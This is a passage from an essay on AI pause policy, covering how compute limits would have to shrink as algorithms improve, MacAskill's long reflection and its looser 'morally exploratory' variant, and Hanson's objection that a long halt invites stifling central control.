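Enforcing a halt on AI would probably become more intrusive over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the authorities would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years to keep AI at the same level of ability. After eight years, the limit would be about 1.5 × 10²⁰, which one H100 chip could reach in three and a half days. Inspectors who began by watching a few hundred data centres would have to watch individual chips. Banning research into algorithms would slow this down, but it would require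 policing what scientists work on.

Defenders of the long reflection can answer that it needs to restrict only a few activities. A ban on sending settlers or probes to other stars would leave families, businesses and most technologies alone, and would require far less control than a ban on all irreversible change. MacAskill doesn't expect a full long reflection and recommends a looser version, a "morally exploratory" world in which many societies try different ways of living, people can argue freely and move between them, and nobody can lock in one set of values. That version needs enough authority to stop a takeover, but no central body to decide when the reflection is over.

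Hanson's objection is weak against a one-month pause, which would end before anyone could build a world government around it, but much stronger against a halt of several decades. But a race could also produce the stifling control he fears, if its winner became strong enough to rule everyone else. A government that took power that way would have no duty to reflect on anything or to give the power back.
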